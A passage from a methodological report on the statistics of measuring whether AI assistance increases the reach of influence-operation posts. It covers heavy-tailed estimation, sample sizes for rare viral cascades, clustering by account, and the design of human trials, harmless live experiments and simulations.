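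Even if the estimate is sound, the standard error α/√k will be too small because it treats posts from the same account as independent. Suppose 200 exceedances come from 20 accounts with ten each, and the logarithms of sizes within an account have a correlation of 0.4. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.4, or 4.6, times as large as for independent posts. At an α of 1.4, the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.21, as if there were only 43 independent posts. Evaluators should therefore resample whole accounts, not individual posts, to calculate the margin of error. If a handful of accounts supply most of the exceedances, resampling will be unreliable too, and only data from more accounts will help.

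## What averages, medians and trimmed means miss

The simplest way to compare AI-assisted posts with other posts is to subtract one group's average from the other's. But the platform data suggest an α between about 1.0 and 1.4 for views and reshares. When α is below 2, a sample average converges slowly to the true average and is usually too low. Medians and trimmed means vary much less from sample to sample, but the few viral posts that do most of the harm barely affect them.

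### How slowly an average settles

When the variance is finite, the typical error of an average over n posts shrinks as n^(−1/2). When the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks only as n^−(1−1/α). The size of the largest post grows as n^(1/α), so that post alone moves the average by an amount proportional to n^(1/α)/n = n^−(1−1/α).

| Tail index α | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold | Large samples whose average is too low |
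|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 (finite variance) | 4 times | 100 times | About 50% |
| 1.4 | 11 times | 3,200 times | 71% |
| 1.2 | 64 times | 1 million times | 83% |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 100 billion times | 91% |

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) reviews a proof that, in general, no estimator of the mean improves faster with more data than the ordinary average does. The median of means splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. It makes very large errors less likely but improves no faster with more data. Faster improvement requires an extra assumption, such as a Pareto-shaped tail.

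*How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) calculates how many heavy-tailed observations it takes to get an average as accurate as one from a bell curve, when single observations are equally spread out. It reports that a Pareto distribution with an α of about 1.14, the "80/20" pattern, needs over a billion more observations. That figure comes from a shortcut formula that overstates the requirement. At an α of 1.5, the shortcut gives about 225,000 observations to match 30 from a bell curve, while solving Taleb's definition directly gives about 500. At 1.4, the direct answer is about 1,000. The gap between heavy-tailed and bell-curve requirements widens as the evaluator needs more precision. Halving the error at 1.4 takes about 11,000 heavy-tailed observations, compared with 120 from a bell curve.

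Online shops have the same problem with customer spending. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (Wang and Burke, 2019) reports that the top 1% of buyers in a set of eBay data accounted for 28% of spending, close to the 27% expected at an α of 1.4. Wang and Burke ran a thousand A/A tests, in which both arms get the same treatment, with two million customers in each arm. The measured difference in average spending still had a standard deviation of 3.75%, so a real change would need to be about 7.5% to stand out.

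### Two identical arms that appear to differ

A small simulation shows what this does to a comparison. Each post's view count is 100 × u^(−1/1.4), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This gives a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 100 views, an α of 1.4 and a true mean of 350. Here are ten draws for each of two arms.

| Arm | Views, from smallest to largest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
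| A | 116, 121, 123, 154, 195, 213, 223, 416, 514, 553 | 263 | 204 |
| B | 106, 124, 136, 201, 271, 277, 309, 504, 874, 3,086 | 589 | 274 |

Both arms come from the same distribution, but one post accounts for 52% of arm B's views. If arm B were the AI-assisted posts, an evaluator might wrongly report that AI had more than doubled average reach.

Arm A is the more typical result, because most samples contain none of the rare, hugely viral posts that raise the true mean. The few samples that do contain one have averages far above the true mean. In samples of 1,000 posts, half of the averages fall below about 325 views, but around one in 90 is more than 700, double the true mean.

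*Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* (2009) reports that sample means are usually far too low when α is below 1 but show no systematic shift when α is above 1. The second finding is correct for the average over many samples, because a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates. But an evaluator usually has only one sample, and when α is 1.4, the mean of that sample will probably be too low.

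Even with 1,000 posts in each arm and no effect from AI, the two arms' averages differ by at least 20% of the true mean in about a quarter of studies. That difference is at least as large as the one AI would cause by giving every post 20% more reach.

### Why t-tests can mislead

A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, and a result beyond about ±2 counts as significant. In the example, the difference is 326 views and the standard error is 292, so t is only 1.1. If the largest post had drawn three million views instead of 3,086, the difference and the standard error would have grown by about the same proportion, leaving t at about 1.0. When the arms are the same size, one giant post therefore seldom causes a false alarm, but the test also can't detect an AI whose only effect is to produce such a post.

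Confidence intervals can fail more seriously, but they don't always. Chen, Kiesel and Woody (2026), in *Studentized inference in randomized experiments when a few units dominate the outcome*, simulated experiments on 4,000 units and checked how often a 95% interval contained the true average effect on those units. When the tail index was 1.2 and each unit had the same luck in either arm, the intervals contained the true effect about 97% of the time.

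When a unit's luck with the treatment was unrelated to its luck without it, the figure fell to 89% on average. For the worst set of units, it was 48% with equal arms and 18% when only a fifth of the units received the treatment. Suppose a post would go viral with AI but not without it, and chance puts it in the comparison arm. The data then don't include the viral version, so the interval is narrow and misses the true effect. Unrelated luck is probably closer to how posts behave, since luck explains so much of their spread. The exact percentages may not apply to posts, however, because the simulated outcomes could be extreme in either direction, while views can only be extremely high.

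Arms of unequal size also bias the test towards the larger arm. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Normality*, drew both arms from the same data on how many videos users of a large platform had published. One arm had 7,500 users and the other 1,500. A test at the 5% level should wrongly favour each arm 2.5% of the time, but it favoured the larger arm 5.0% of the time and the smaller one 1.2%. The small arm usually lacks an extreme value, which makes both its average and its standard error too low. If an evaluator has few AI-assisted posts and many comparison posts, the test will too often suggest that AI reduces reach.

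For that data, Gong and colleagues calculated that the t-test becomes reliable at about 35,000 users, and for some other measures at hundreds of millions. They also offer a correction for smaller samples. Neither the thresholds nor the correction suits views with an α of 1.4, because both assume a finite fourth moment (the average of the fourth power of the outcome), which requires an α above 4.

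### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails too

The bootstrap is unreliable when the variance is infinite. It draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the margin of error. With infinite variance, that spread depends mainly on how many times each resample includes the largest post. A resample of arm B leaves out the 3,086-view post 35% of the time, includes it once 39% of the time and includes it more than once 26% of the time. The resampled averages therefore cluster around 311, 589 and 866 views. No resample can contain a post larger than the largest one in the data, although the next real sample might.

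More data does not fix this, because the bootstrap distribution stays random and non-normal however large the sample is. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev, 2025) uses this failure as a warning sign by testing whether a limited number of bootstrap results follow a normal distribution. A rejection is a good reason not to trust the usual interval. A pass is weaker evidence that the interval is reliable, because the number of bootstrap results tested can grow only slowly with the sample size. One cautious choice the paper mentions is the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is only about seven for 1,000 posts.

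*Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015) recommends drawing resamples much smaller than the original sample, which gives valid results when the original sample is very large. Wang and Burke warn that this remedy can be quite unreliable in practice.

The bootstrap still works for the tail index, because the Hill estimator averages logarithms, which have a finite variance. It also works for the share of posts above a threshold, provided enough posts pass it.

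### What the usual repairs estimate

Analysts usually respond to heavy tails with methods that limit the influence of the largest values, such as medians and trimmed means. These methods give steadier estimates than the plain average because each estimates a quantity other than the mean. The table gives the value of each quantity for the simulated distribution.

| Method | Quantity it estimates | True value |
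|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Mean views per post | 350 |
| Median | Views of the middle post | 164 |
| Average of logarithms | Geometric mean of views | 204 |
| Trimming the top 1% | Mean views of the other 99% of posts | 259 |
| Capping at 2,683 views (the 99th percentile) | Mean views if nothing above 2,683 counts | 283 |

The median ignores how large the biggest posts are. For reshares it may be useless, because at least 70% of tweets in the 2011–12 data had none, so the median would be zero in both arms unless AI changed the typical post a lot. Taking logarithms uses every post but shrinks the differences between them, so a post with a million views counts only three times as much as one with 100. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, and the common fix of adding 1 to every count changes the quantity being measured again.

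Trimming removes the largest posts. Ting, Gorbachev and Shen (2026), in *Outlier Impact*, describe a method at Meta that removes outliers only when they would distort a test's false positive rate. They note that excluding a thousandth of the data barely affects a test's ability to detect an effect. That is reasonable for an ordinary product test, but if one post in 1,000 passes the harmful threshold, the excluded thousandth may contain all the harmful posts.

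Capping keeps the large posts but counts them only up to a limit. Wang and Burke found that capping reduced the mean squared error of an estimated lift by about a factor of 1,000, but they simulated only small lifts, between 0.5% and 2.2%. The best cap rose with the size of the effect, because a larger effect tends to put more observations in the tail, where the cap reduces their values.

Both arms must also share a cap. When Wang and Burke capped each arm at its own 99th percentile, 79 of 500 A/A tests were significant at the 10% level, when 50 were expected. A single cap based on both arms reduced the number to 46. They preferred Huber regression, which reduces the weight of extreme values without a hard limit, but it too estimates something other than the mean when the data are skewed.

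*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* (2021) holds that heavy-tailed experiments need aggressive downweighting and truncation to control the variance. There is a good argument for this, because a slightly biased estimate is often more useful than an unbiased one with very high variance. For influence operations, however, the bias comes from discounting the posts that do most of the harm.

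### When an average-case measure is enough

Measures of the typical post are informative if AI multiplies every post's reach by the same factor. If each post gets 20% more views, the median and the geometric mean both rise by 20%. With 1,000 posts per arm from the simulated distribution, the ratio of geometric means would have a standard error of about 3%, so an evaluator could easily detect a 20% gain. The evaluator could then calculate the effect on the tail. If α is 1.4, the share of posts passing a high threshold rises by 29%.

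Ordinary averages also work for outcomes that cannot be extreme, such as a change of opinion on a 100-point scale, so the persuasion experiments can compare means without these problems. Averaging harm works too if harm grows much more slowly than views.

AI may be dangerous even if it makes the typical post worse, because it may also make outcomes more variable. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) simulates the opposite case, an experiment in which 95% of units gain 2 points and 5% lose 50, for an average effect of −0.6. Suppose that AI lowers the minimum views per post from 100 to 70 because its text is usually dull, but also lowers α from 1.4 to 1.2 because a few posts do extremely well. The last column below shows the result, alongside two simpler changes.

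| Measure | Every post gets 20% more reach | α falls to 1.3 | Minimum falls to 70 and α to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +20% | +4% | −24% |
| Geometric mean | +20% | +6% | −21% |
| Mean without the top 1% | +20% | +11% | −12% |
| Mean capped at 2,683 views | +18% | +9% | −11% |
| Mean | +20% | +24% | +20% |
| Share of posts with at least 10,000 views | +29% | +58% | +64% |

In the last column, all four repaired measures make the operation look less effective with AI. AI-assisted posts are less likely than comparison posts to pass any threshold between 70 and about 850 views, and only 5% of comparison posts get more views than that. But AI makes posts with at least a million views four times as common. The plain mean moves in the right direction, but a study of ordinary size could easily miss a 20% change in it.

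Real experiments produce the same conflict. *Bayesian X-Learner* (2026) reanalysed a trial in which a retailer sent marketing emails to some of 42,613 customers. The plain average put the email's effect at $0.77 of extra spending per customer, while robust estimators put it near zero, because most of the apparent gain came from a few big spenders. The data can't show whether the email caused those purchases or they happened by chance. An evaluator who sees this pattern in posts should report both results and treat the effect on the most viral posts as unresolved. A narrower interval is not a good enough reason to choose the robust estimate.

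Comparing the arms at several points in the distribution, such as the median, the 90th percentile and the 99th, can test whether AI multiplies every post's reach by the same factor. If it does, the ratio of reach between the arms should be about the same at each point. A ratio that rises towards the top suggests that a typical-post measure understates the effect on large posts. But with 1,000 posts per arm, only ten in each lie above the 99th percentile, and the ratio there has a margin of error of more than 60% at an α of 1.4. Similar ratios at the lower percentiles support the assumption of a constant factor for ordinary posts, but extending it to posts with a million views is a guess.

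## Calculating the sample size needed to detect uplift

An evaluator can avoid guessing how AI affects the largest posts by counting the posts in each arm that pass a high threshold. Such posts are rare, so the test needs a large sample. If cascades of at least 100 accounts are as rare as they were on Twitter in 2011–12, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 98,000 independent posts in each arm.

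### Comparing two rare rates

Each arm needs approximately

n = 7.85 × (1/p1 + 1/p2) / (ln RR)²

posts. Here p1 is the exceedance rate without AI, p2 is the rate with AI, and RR is the exceedance rate ratio, p2/p1. The 7.85 reflects two choices about error. With a two-sided 5% test, a study of an AI that has no effect will wrongly report one 5% of the time, counting both increases and decreases. With 80% power, a study has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true ratio is RR. On a bell curve these choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.842 standard errors, and 7.85 is the square of their sum. For 90% power, the figure is 10.5, so the study needs about a third more posts.

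The other terms describe how much the counts vary by chance. Among n comparison posts, the evaluator can expect np1 exceedances. The number of rare, independent events follows a Poisson distribution, and the logarithm of such a count has a variance of about one divided by the expected count. The logarithm of the observed ratio therefore has a variance of about 1/(np1) + 1/(np2). The study is large enough when ln RR is at least 2.8 times the square root of that variance, and solving for n gives the formula. *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* (Cundill and Alexander, 2015) gives a more general formula that reduces to this one for Poisson counts and arms of equal size.

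For a doubling from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000, 1/p1 is 4,000, 1/p2 is 2,000 and (ln 2)² is 0.48, so n is 7.85 × 6,000/0.48, or about 98,000. The table covers other effects and the rate for cascades of 1,000 accounts, which was 1 in 100,000.

| True effect of AI on the exceedance rate | Posts per arm at 1 in 4,000 | Posts per arm at 1 in 100,000 | Expected exceedances without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
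| Triples it | 35,000 | 870,000 | 9 and 26 |
| Doubles it | 98,000 | 2.45 million | 25 and 49 |
| Raises it by 50% | 318,000 | 8 million | 80 and 119 |
| Raises it by 29% | 855,000 | 21 million | 214 and 276 |
| Raises it by 20% | 1.7 million | 43 million | 433 and 519 |

The 29% row is the earlier case where AI gives every post 20% more reach and α is 1.4. The last column is the same for both base rates because the study's power depends on the number of exceedances, not the number of posts that produced them.

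The formula is an approximation. In simulations by Cundill and Alexander, the Poisson version gave slightly larger samples than necessary when effects were large, but the simulated events were much more common than viral posts. With 98,000 posts per arm, an exact test, which suits small counts better, has slightly less than 80% power to detect a doubling. The estimate of the effect would also be imprecise. If the observed ratio were 2, the 95% interval would run from about 1.2 to 3.2.

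Smaller studies are much less reliable. With 10,000 posts per arm and a base rate of 1 in 4,000, the evaluator can expect 2.5 exceedances without AI and five with it if AI doubles the rate. An exact test would detect this doubling only about 7% of the time, and when it did, the estimated effect would be too large. Twelve exceedances with AI against three without would be significant, but 11 against three would not, so a significant result would nearly always suggest that AI had at least quadrupled the rate.

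Few operations publish enough for such a study. ISD's data on Operation Overload cover 135 items on X over three months. At that pace, one campaign would take about 180 years to publish 98,000 items.

Ordinary posts are easier to collect than AI-assisted ones, so an evaluator may be able to make the comparison arm much larger. If that arm is practically unlimited, detecting a doubling from 1 in 4,000 with an exact test takes roughly 45,000 AI-assisted posts. Setting the comparison arm's variance to zero in the formula gives only 33,000, which is too few because the formula's approximation is poor here.

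A higher base rate reduces the required sample size much more. In the 2020–21 Facebook data, which exclude posts that nobody reshared, 1.2% of posts got 100 or more reshares. At that rate, about 2,000 posts per arm are enough to detect a doubling. But the evaluator would also have to exclude posts that nobody reshared, and AI may affect which posts get reshared.

### When no post passes the threshold

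A small study will often find no exceedances among its AI-assisted posts, but this proves little about the true exceedance rate. By the rule of three, if none of n independent posts passes the threshold, the 95% upper limit on the exceedance rate is about 3/n. This is because the chance that all n posts fall short is (1 − p)^n, where p is the exceedance rate, and setting this chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n when n is more than about 30.

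*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limit on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

If none of 10,000 AI-assisted posts exceeds the threshold, the upper limit on the rate is 3 in 10,000. This is above the base rate of 1 in 4,000, or 2.5 in 10,000, so the result does not show that AI made large cascades rarer, and AI could have raised their rate by 20%. The result does count against a doubling, to 5 in 10,000. For cascades of 1,000 accounts, the same upper limit is 30 times the base rate, so AI could have made them 20 times as common without the study finding one.

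Ruling out a doubling this way would take 6,000 posts without an exceedance at a base rate of 1 in 4,000, or 150,000 at 1 in 100,000. An evaluator can't plan on that result, because even if AI had no effect, the chance of no exceedance would be only 22% in each study. The comparison also assumes that the base rate applies to the operation's accounts.

### Telling two tail indices apart

Comparing tail indices also takes large samples. Because the Hill estimate's standard error is about α/√k, the number of exceedances needed in each arm is

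k = 7.85 × (α1² + α2²) / (α1 − α2)².

Distinguishing a tail index of 1.4 from one of 1.3 requires k = 7.85 × (1.4² + 1.3²)/0.1², or about 2,900 exceedances per arm. If 1 in 4,000 posts exceeds the threshold, each arm needs about 11 million posts. Detecting a fall from 1.4 to 1.2 requires about 670 exceedances, or 2.7 million posts, per arm.

An evaluator needs fewer posts if the Pareto tail starts at a lower view count. In the earlier example, where one post in ten passes 100 views, getting 2,900 exceedances takes only 29,000 posts. An evaluator with good view counts could collect that many, provided the tail is Pareto from 100 views upwards.

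If AI changes only α, comparing Hill estimates of α takes fewer posts than counting the cascades that pass a higher threshold. Suppose α falls from 1.4 to 1.3 for cascades above 100 accounts, which raises the share reaching 1,000 accounts by 26%. Detecting this change takes about 27 million posts per arm with counts alone and 11 million with Hill estimates. Hill estimates need fewer posts because they use the size of every cascade above 100 accounts, but this advantage depends on the Pareto formula being right. They also wouldn't detect a doubling in the number of cascades of every size above 100, because that would leave α unchanged.

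### Posts from the same account or campaign

The calculations so far treat posts as independent, but posts from one account share followers. If each account publishes in only one arm, the evaluator has to multiply the sample size by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of posts per account and ρ is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between accounts. When ρ is 0, the members of a cluster (here, the posts from one account) are independent, and when ρ is 1, they all have the same outcome (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*). Dividing the number of posts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent posts that would be equally informative.

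For rare events, even a small ρ can substantially increase the sample size needed. For a yes-or-no outcome, ρ equals k²p/(1 − p), where p is the exceedance rate and k is now the standard deviation of the accounts' own exceedance rates divided by their mean. Suppose 1% of accounts produce all the exceedances, at equal rates. Then k² is 99 and, with p at 1 in 4,000, ρ is about 0.025. With 100 posts per account, the design effect is about 3.5, so a sample of 98,000 posts is only as informative as 28,000 independent ones. To detect a doubling, the evaluator needs about 338,000 posts per arm from 3,400 accounts, and only about 34 of those accounts could produce a large cascade.

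Collecting more posts from each account does little to reduce the number of accounts needed. Even with 1,000 posts per account, or 2.5 million posts per arm, the study needs about 2,500 accounts per arm, and no number of posts per account would bring that below about 2,400. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* similarly advises that the number of clusters (here, accounts) usually matters more than their size. Having every account publish both kinds of post can avoid much of the extra sample size that clustering requires.

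Accounts also differ in how much they post, and Rutterford and colleagues warn that using the average cluster size then gives too small a sample. An adjustment by Eldridge and colleagues, described in *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss*, divides the standard deviation of cluster size by its mean, squares the result, adds one, and multiplies m by the total. If accounts average 100 posts with a standard deviation of 200, the design effect in the example rises from 3.5 to about 13, and the required sample rises to 1.3 million posts per arm. Eldridge and colleagues designed the adjustment for continuous outcomes, so it is only a rough guide for exceedances.

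The evaluator must also choose ρ before the study, and estimates of it for rare events are unreliable. *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes* (Pagel, Prost and colleagues, 2011) estimates ρ from five community health trials in Bangladesh, India and Malawi. The estimates for maternal death varied widely, and the paper recommends planning with a range of values. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* gives that range as 0 to 0.00051.

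Even a ρ of 0.0005 matters when clusters are large. If an evaluator compares whole campaigns of 10,000 posts each, the design effect is 6, and detecting a doubling from 1 in 4,000 takes 59 campaigns per arm. The true ρ for campaigns is probably higher, since one campaign may have a celebrity's help while another has only new accounts.

### Setting the threshold

A cascade of 100 accounts may do little harm, but raising the threshold above that size soon makes the study too expensive. Goel and colleagues put the rate of "viral hits" at closer to one in a million. They considered a few hundred hits arguably just enough for reliable statistics, and collecting that many takes about a billion cascades. If the baseline rate is one in a million, detecting a doubling of it takes about 25 million posts per arm.

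How much a lower threshold helps depends on how AI changes the reach of posts. The table uses the Twitter base rate to compare two of the earlier cases: a 20% gain in reach for every post, and a fall in α from 1.4 to 1.3 above 100 accounts.

| Threshold (accounts in the cascade) | Share of comparison posts above it | Posts per arm if every post spreads 20% further | Posts per arm if α falls to 1.3 |
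|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 4,000 | 855,000 | Cannot detect it |
| 300 | 1 in 19,000 | 4 million | 23 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 21 million | 27 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 540 million | 152 million |

If every post spreads 20% further, the exceedance rate ratio stays at 1.29 as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold tenfold only makes the required sample 25 times as large. If the tail exponent α falls instead, the ratio grows with the threshold but exceedances become rarer. The required sample is then smallest at a threshold of roughly 400, where it is about 21 million posts per arm. To choose that threshold in advance, an evaluator would need to know that the two tails separate at 100.

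Using every post takes the same trade-off further. If sizes follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.4 and AI increases every post's reach by 20%, comparing the average logarithms of reach takes only about 240 posts per arm. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021) notes that tests based on ranks may also establish that a treatment has an effect when the confidence interval for the average includes zero. Such a test can show whether AI changes anything with relatively few posts, but it has the same weaknesses as other measures of the typical post when the concern is the largest posts.

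The evaluator can set the threshold based on the number of posts available. To detect a doubling, the evaluator should expect about 25 posts in the comparison arm to pass the threshold, so with 10,000 posts per arm, it should be a view count that about 1 in 400 ordinary posts pass. In the simulated view counts used earlier, with a minimum of 100 views and an α of 1.4, that is about 7,300 views. With 1,000 posts per arm, it is about 1,400.

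If that threshold is too low to matter for harm, the evaluator can't answer the main question by counting exceedances. The evaluator can still use it as the main threshold and report the counts at higher ones, but extending the result to much larger posts requires an assumption, such as the same exceedance rate ratio at every size. The evaluator should choose the main threshold before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the one with the largest effect makes a false positive more likely.

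### Advertising experiments with millions of customers

Advertisers face a similar problem, even though they have far more data than anyone studying influence operations. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 online experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, and the campaigns cost $2.8 million in total. The median 95% interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical experiment could not distinguish a large profit from a large loss.

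Their working paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), reports that only 10 of the 25 experiments could reliably detect whether a break-even campaign had any effect on customers, and only three could distinguish a 50% return from zero. The median campaign would have had to be nine times larger to distinguish a 50% return from zero, and the median retail experiment 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from zero.

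Advertising experiments need large samples because sales vary enormously between customers while the effect of an advertisement is small. In a representative retail campaign, average sales were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, and a 25% return required an extra $0.35 of sales per person. According to *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, detecting that effect with 80% power takes 1.4 million customers, or about 700,000 per arm.

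Detecting uplift in viral posts takes a larger sample than detecting an equal percentage increase in sales, because the required sample grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. That ratio was about 11 for sales, and it is 63 for a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 1 in 4,000. The $0.35 was a 5% increase in sales, and detecting a 5% increase in the exceedance rate takes about 26 million posts per arm.

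Detecting a doubling takes far fewer posts, so a useful study is still possible if AI has a large effect. But small effects may matter too. Advertising can be profitable even if it changes the behaviour of very few people, because each advertisement costs little. AI-written posts are also cheap, so an operator may gain from an increase in reach that no realistic study could detect.

Lewis and Rao also warn that underpowered experiments that do find an effect tend to overstate it, as in the example of 12 exceedances against three. Readers should therefore be wary of a small study that reports a very large uplift, even if the result is statistically significant.

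A larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. Lewis and Rao call selection bias "a crippling concern" for observational studies of advertising, because advertisers choose whom to target. Influence operators likewise choose which accounts publish AI-written posts. In the earlier example of Facebook photos, AI had no effect, but differences in who posted them produced a ratio of 1.32. With about 3,000 photos per arm, there would be an 80% chance of finding that false uplift statistically significant, and more photos would raise that chance.

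## Designing an experiment or simulation

Random assignment removes selection bias because chance decides which posts involve AI. Researchers can randomise which people get to use AI, which posts an account publishes, or which conditions apply on a simulated platform. These designs measure different factors of expected harm (N × p × s × h).

| Design | Number of posts (N) | Chance and size of exceedances (p and s) | Harm per person reached (h) |
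|---|---|---|---|
| People do a task with or without AI | Measures output per hour, but not access to accounts | Does not measure them | Measures it if other participants read the texts |
| Live posting experiment | Researchers fix it in advance | Measures them for the content and accounts in the study | Needs a separate survey |
| Simulated platform | Depends on the simulation's rules | Depends on the simulation's rules | Depends on the simulation's rules |

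An evaluator has to combine designs to estimate the whole effect, for example by multiplying the change in output from a task trial by the exceedance rate ratio from a live experiment.

### Trials in which people do a task

In a human uplift study, researchers give some participants access to AI but not others, then compare how well the two groups do the same task. For influence operations, participants could write posts to a fixed brief in a fixed time, and raters who don't know which posts involved AI could judge which are usable. Musser had to guess how much faster people review drafts than write them and how many drafts are usable. A trial could measure both without publishing any of the posts.

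Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025 about 16 such studies, seven of which looked at misuse. The median study had 110 participants, which is enough to measure output but far too few to measure reach. If the standard deviation of people's output is half the mean, a trial with 55 people in each arm has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in output of about 30%. But if all 110 people wrote 20 posts each and the researchers published them, the expected number of cascades of 100 accounts would be only about 0.5 at the 2011–12 Twitter rate.

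Interviewees identified several threats to such a trial's validity. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, and the students or professionals who stand in for them have different motives and incentives. An experienced propagandist may gain less speed from AI than a student does, but more help with a foreign language. Results also depend on participants' experience with AI. One interviewee expected a complete novice to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Researchers can measure this experience beforehand, balance it between the trial's arms and offer training.

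The AI may also change during the study. An interviewee planning a cybersecurity trial noticed that a model began refusing more requests after an update. A change like this could seriously distort a trial on influence operations, because safety filters may block some of the posts that participants need to write. Researchers can ask the developer for a fixed version or use a downloaded model, which nobody else can update.

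Participants assigned to work without AI can easily use it anyway, which makes the measured effect too small. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, monitoring and an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. Expectations are harder to deal with, because participants know whether they have AI and may work differently as a result.

Researchers reported these problems from experience, and the interviews do not show how large each one is. Most of the studies concerned other subjects, especially biology. But all the problems could arise in a trial on influence operations, and even a trial that avoided them would not measure p or s.

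### A live posting experiment with harmless content

Researchers have to publish posts to measure reach. A feasible experiment would use harmless content, such as facts about birds or news of library events, on accounts that the researchers openly own or whose owners have agreed to take part. For each account, the researchers choose pairs of similar time slots, such as 6 pm on two successive Tuesdays, and give each slot a different brief of the same kind. Writers prepare two posts for every brief, one with AI and one without. A coin toss decides which slot gets its AI post, and the other slot gets its human post. The researchers count each post's views after the same length of time, such as seven days.

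This pairing removes the effect of differences in follower counts because each account contributes equally to both arms. A post's views are roughly the account's usual audience multiplied by a content factor and a luck factor. Dividing one post's views by those of the other post in the pair cancels the usual audience, whether the account has about 800 followers or over 600,000, as in the Fish Food batch.

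Pairing also reduces noise. Suppose the logarithm of views has a standard deviation of 1.5 between accounts and 1 between posts from the same account. Detecting a 20% gain in typical reach then takes about 470 pairs, compared with about 1,500 posts per arm if every post came from a different account.

Pairing doesn't make viral posts more common, so detecting a doubling of their rate from 1 in 4,000 still takes about 98,000 pairs. With 2,000 pairs, an evaluator would need to set the threshold at about 2,300 views, which about one in 80 ordinary posts passes in the simulated distribution used earlier. The study also needs many different accounts, because AI may help some much more than others.

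Interference between posts can still bias the result. If an AI-written post goes viral and brings the account new followers, the next human-written post will reach them too. Random ordering spreads this benefit over both arms, so the comparison misses any follower growth that AI caused. A longer gap between posts reduces competition for the same followers' attention, but the account keeps its new followers. To measure growth, researchers would have to assign whole accounts to AI or human writing for months, and differences between accounts would then affect the comparison again.

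Ranking algorithms cause a different problem because they may show the posts being compared to different mixes of users. *A/B Testing Caution*, a summary of work by Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz, explains that advertising platforms do this with competing versions of an advertisement, so the difference in response reflects the users as well as the content. If the evaluator only wants to know how many people a post reaches on that platform, the algorithm's response is part of the effect being estimated. It becomes a bias if the evaluator wants to know whether AI text is more engaging to the same readers. The result also may not apply after the algorithm changes.

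The biggest drawback is that AI might help differently with a false political story than with a fact about birds. Researchers should also follow any rule that requires labels on AI-written posts, which a covert operator would ignore, and the labels may reduce reach.

A larger version of the experiment might be possible when a platform introduces an AI writing tool. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway. If technical limits determine who gets the tool first, the evaluator can compare posts by users with early access to posts by users still waiting. This could supply the hundreds of thousands of posts that a research team could never publish itself, although the users would not be influence operators.

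### The ethical limit on live experiments

Researchers should not post deceptive material to make a live experiment more realistic. People who see the posts have not agreed to take part in a study. Once they reshare a false claim, the researchers can't withdraw it or get a correction to everyone who saw it.

The heavy tail makes this objection stronger. A study designed to detect a doubling in the rate of large cascades from 1 in 4,000 posts would be expected to produce about 74 of them across its two arms. If the posts were deceptive, the researchers would be causing the harm they set out to measure, and they couldn't know beforehand how large the biggest cascade would be.

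A safer alternative is to show deceptive text to volunteers in a closed mock feed and correct the false claims afterwards. The researchers could measure whether volunteers are more willing to reshare posts written with AI. This would give some evidence about p, but not about how far a post would spread among strangers.

### What simulated platforms measure

Simulations avoid these ethical problems. *POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao et al., 2026) gives this as one reason to simulate public opinion instead of experimenting on it. Researchers can also simulate the same situation with and without an intervention, but it is hard to know whether a simulation's results apply to a real platform.

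In *IO Factory*, language-model agents play both the operators and the ordinary users, called civilians. For the main comparisons, the researchers simulated 10,000 civilians with and without 1,000 operators, and ran each comparison 13 times. They measured how much further the civilians' beliefs moved towards the campaign's goal when operators were present. By this measure, on a scale from 0 to 10, a campaign against public institutions lowered trust in them by 0.34 points, and another campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.13 points.

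The baseline had no campaign, so these figures do not estimate AI uplift. To measure uplift, the simulation would need a condition in which operators write only as quickly and as well as people can without AI. The campaign was also very large for its audience, with one operator for every ten civilians. The same language model wrote the posts and judged how persuasive they were, so the results may partly reflect the model's bias toward its own writing. *IO Factory* states that its results do not estimate real-world persuasion and that any claim about the outside world would require calibration.

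The simulation records reach and resharing separately from beliefs. About half the civilians interacted with an operator. In the runs that included the Russia campaign, the measure of how much civilians passed content on averaged 0.154, with a standard deviation of 0.375 between runs. The standard deviation is more than twice the mean, which suggests that one or two of the 13 runs may account for most of the average, a common problem with heavy-tailed data.

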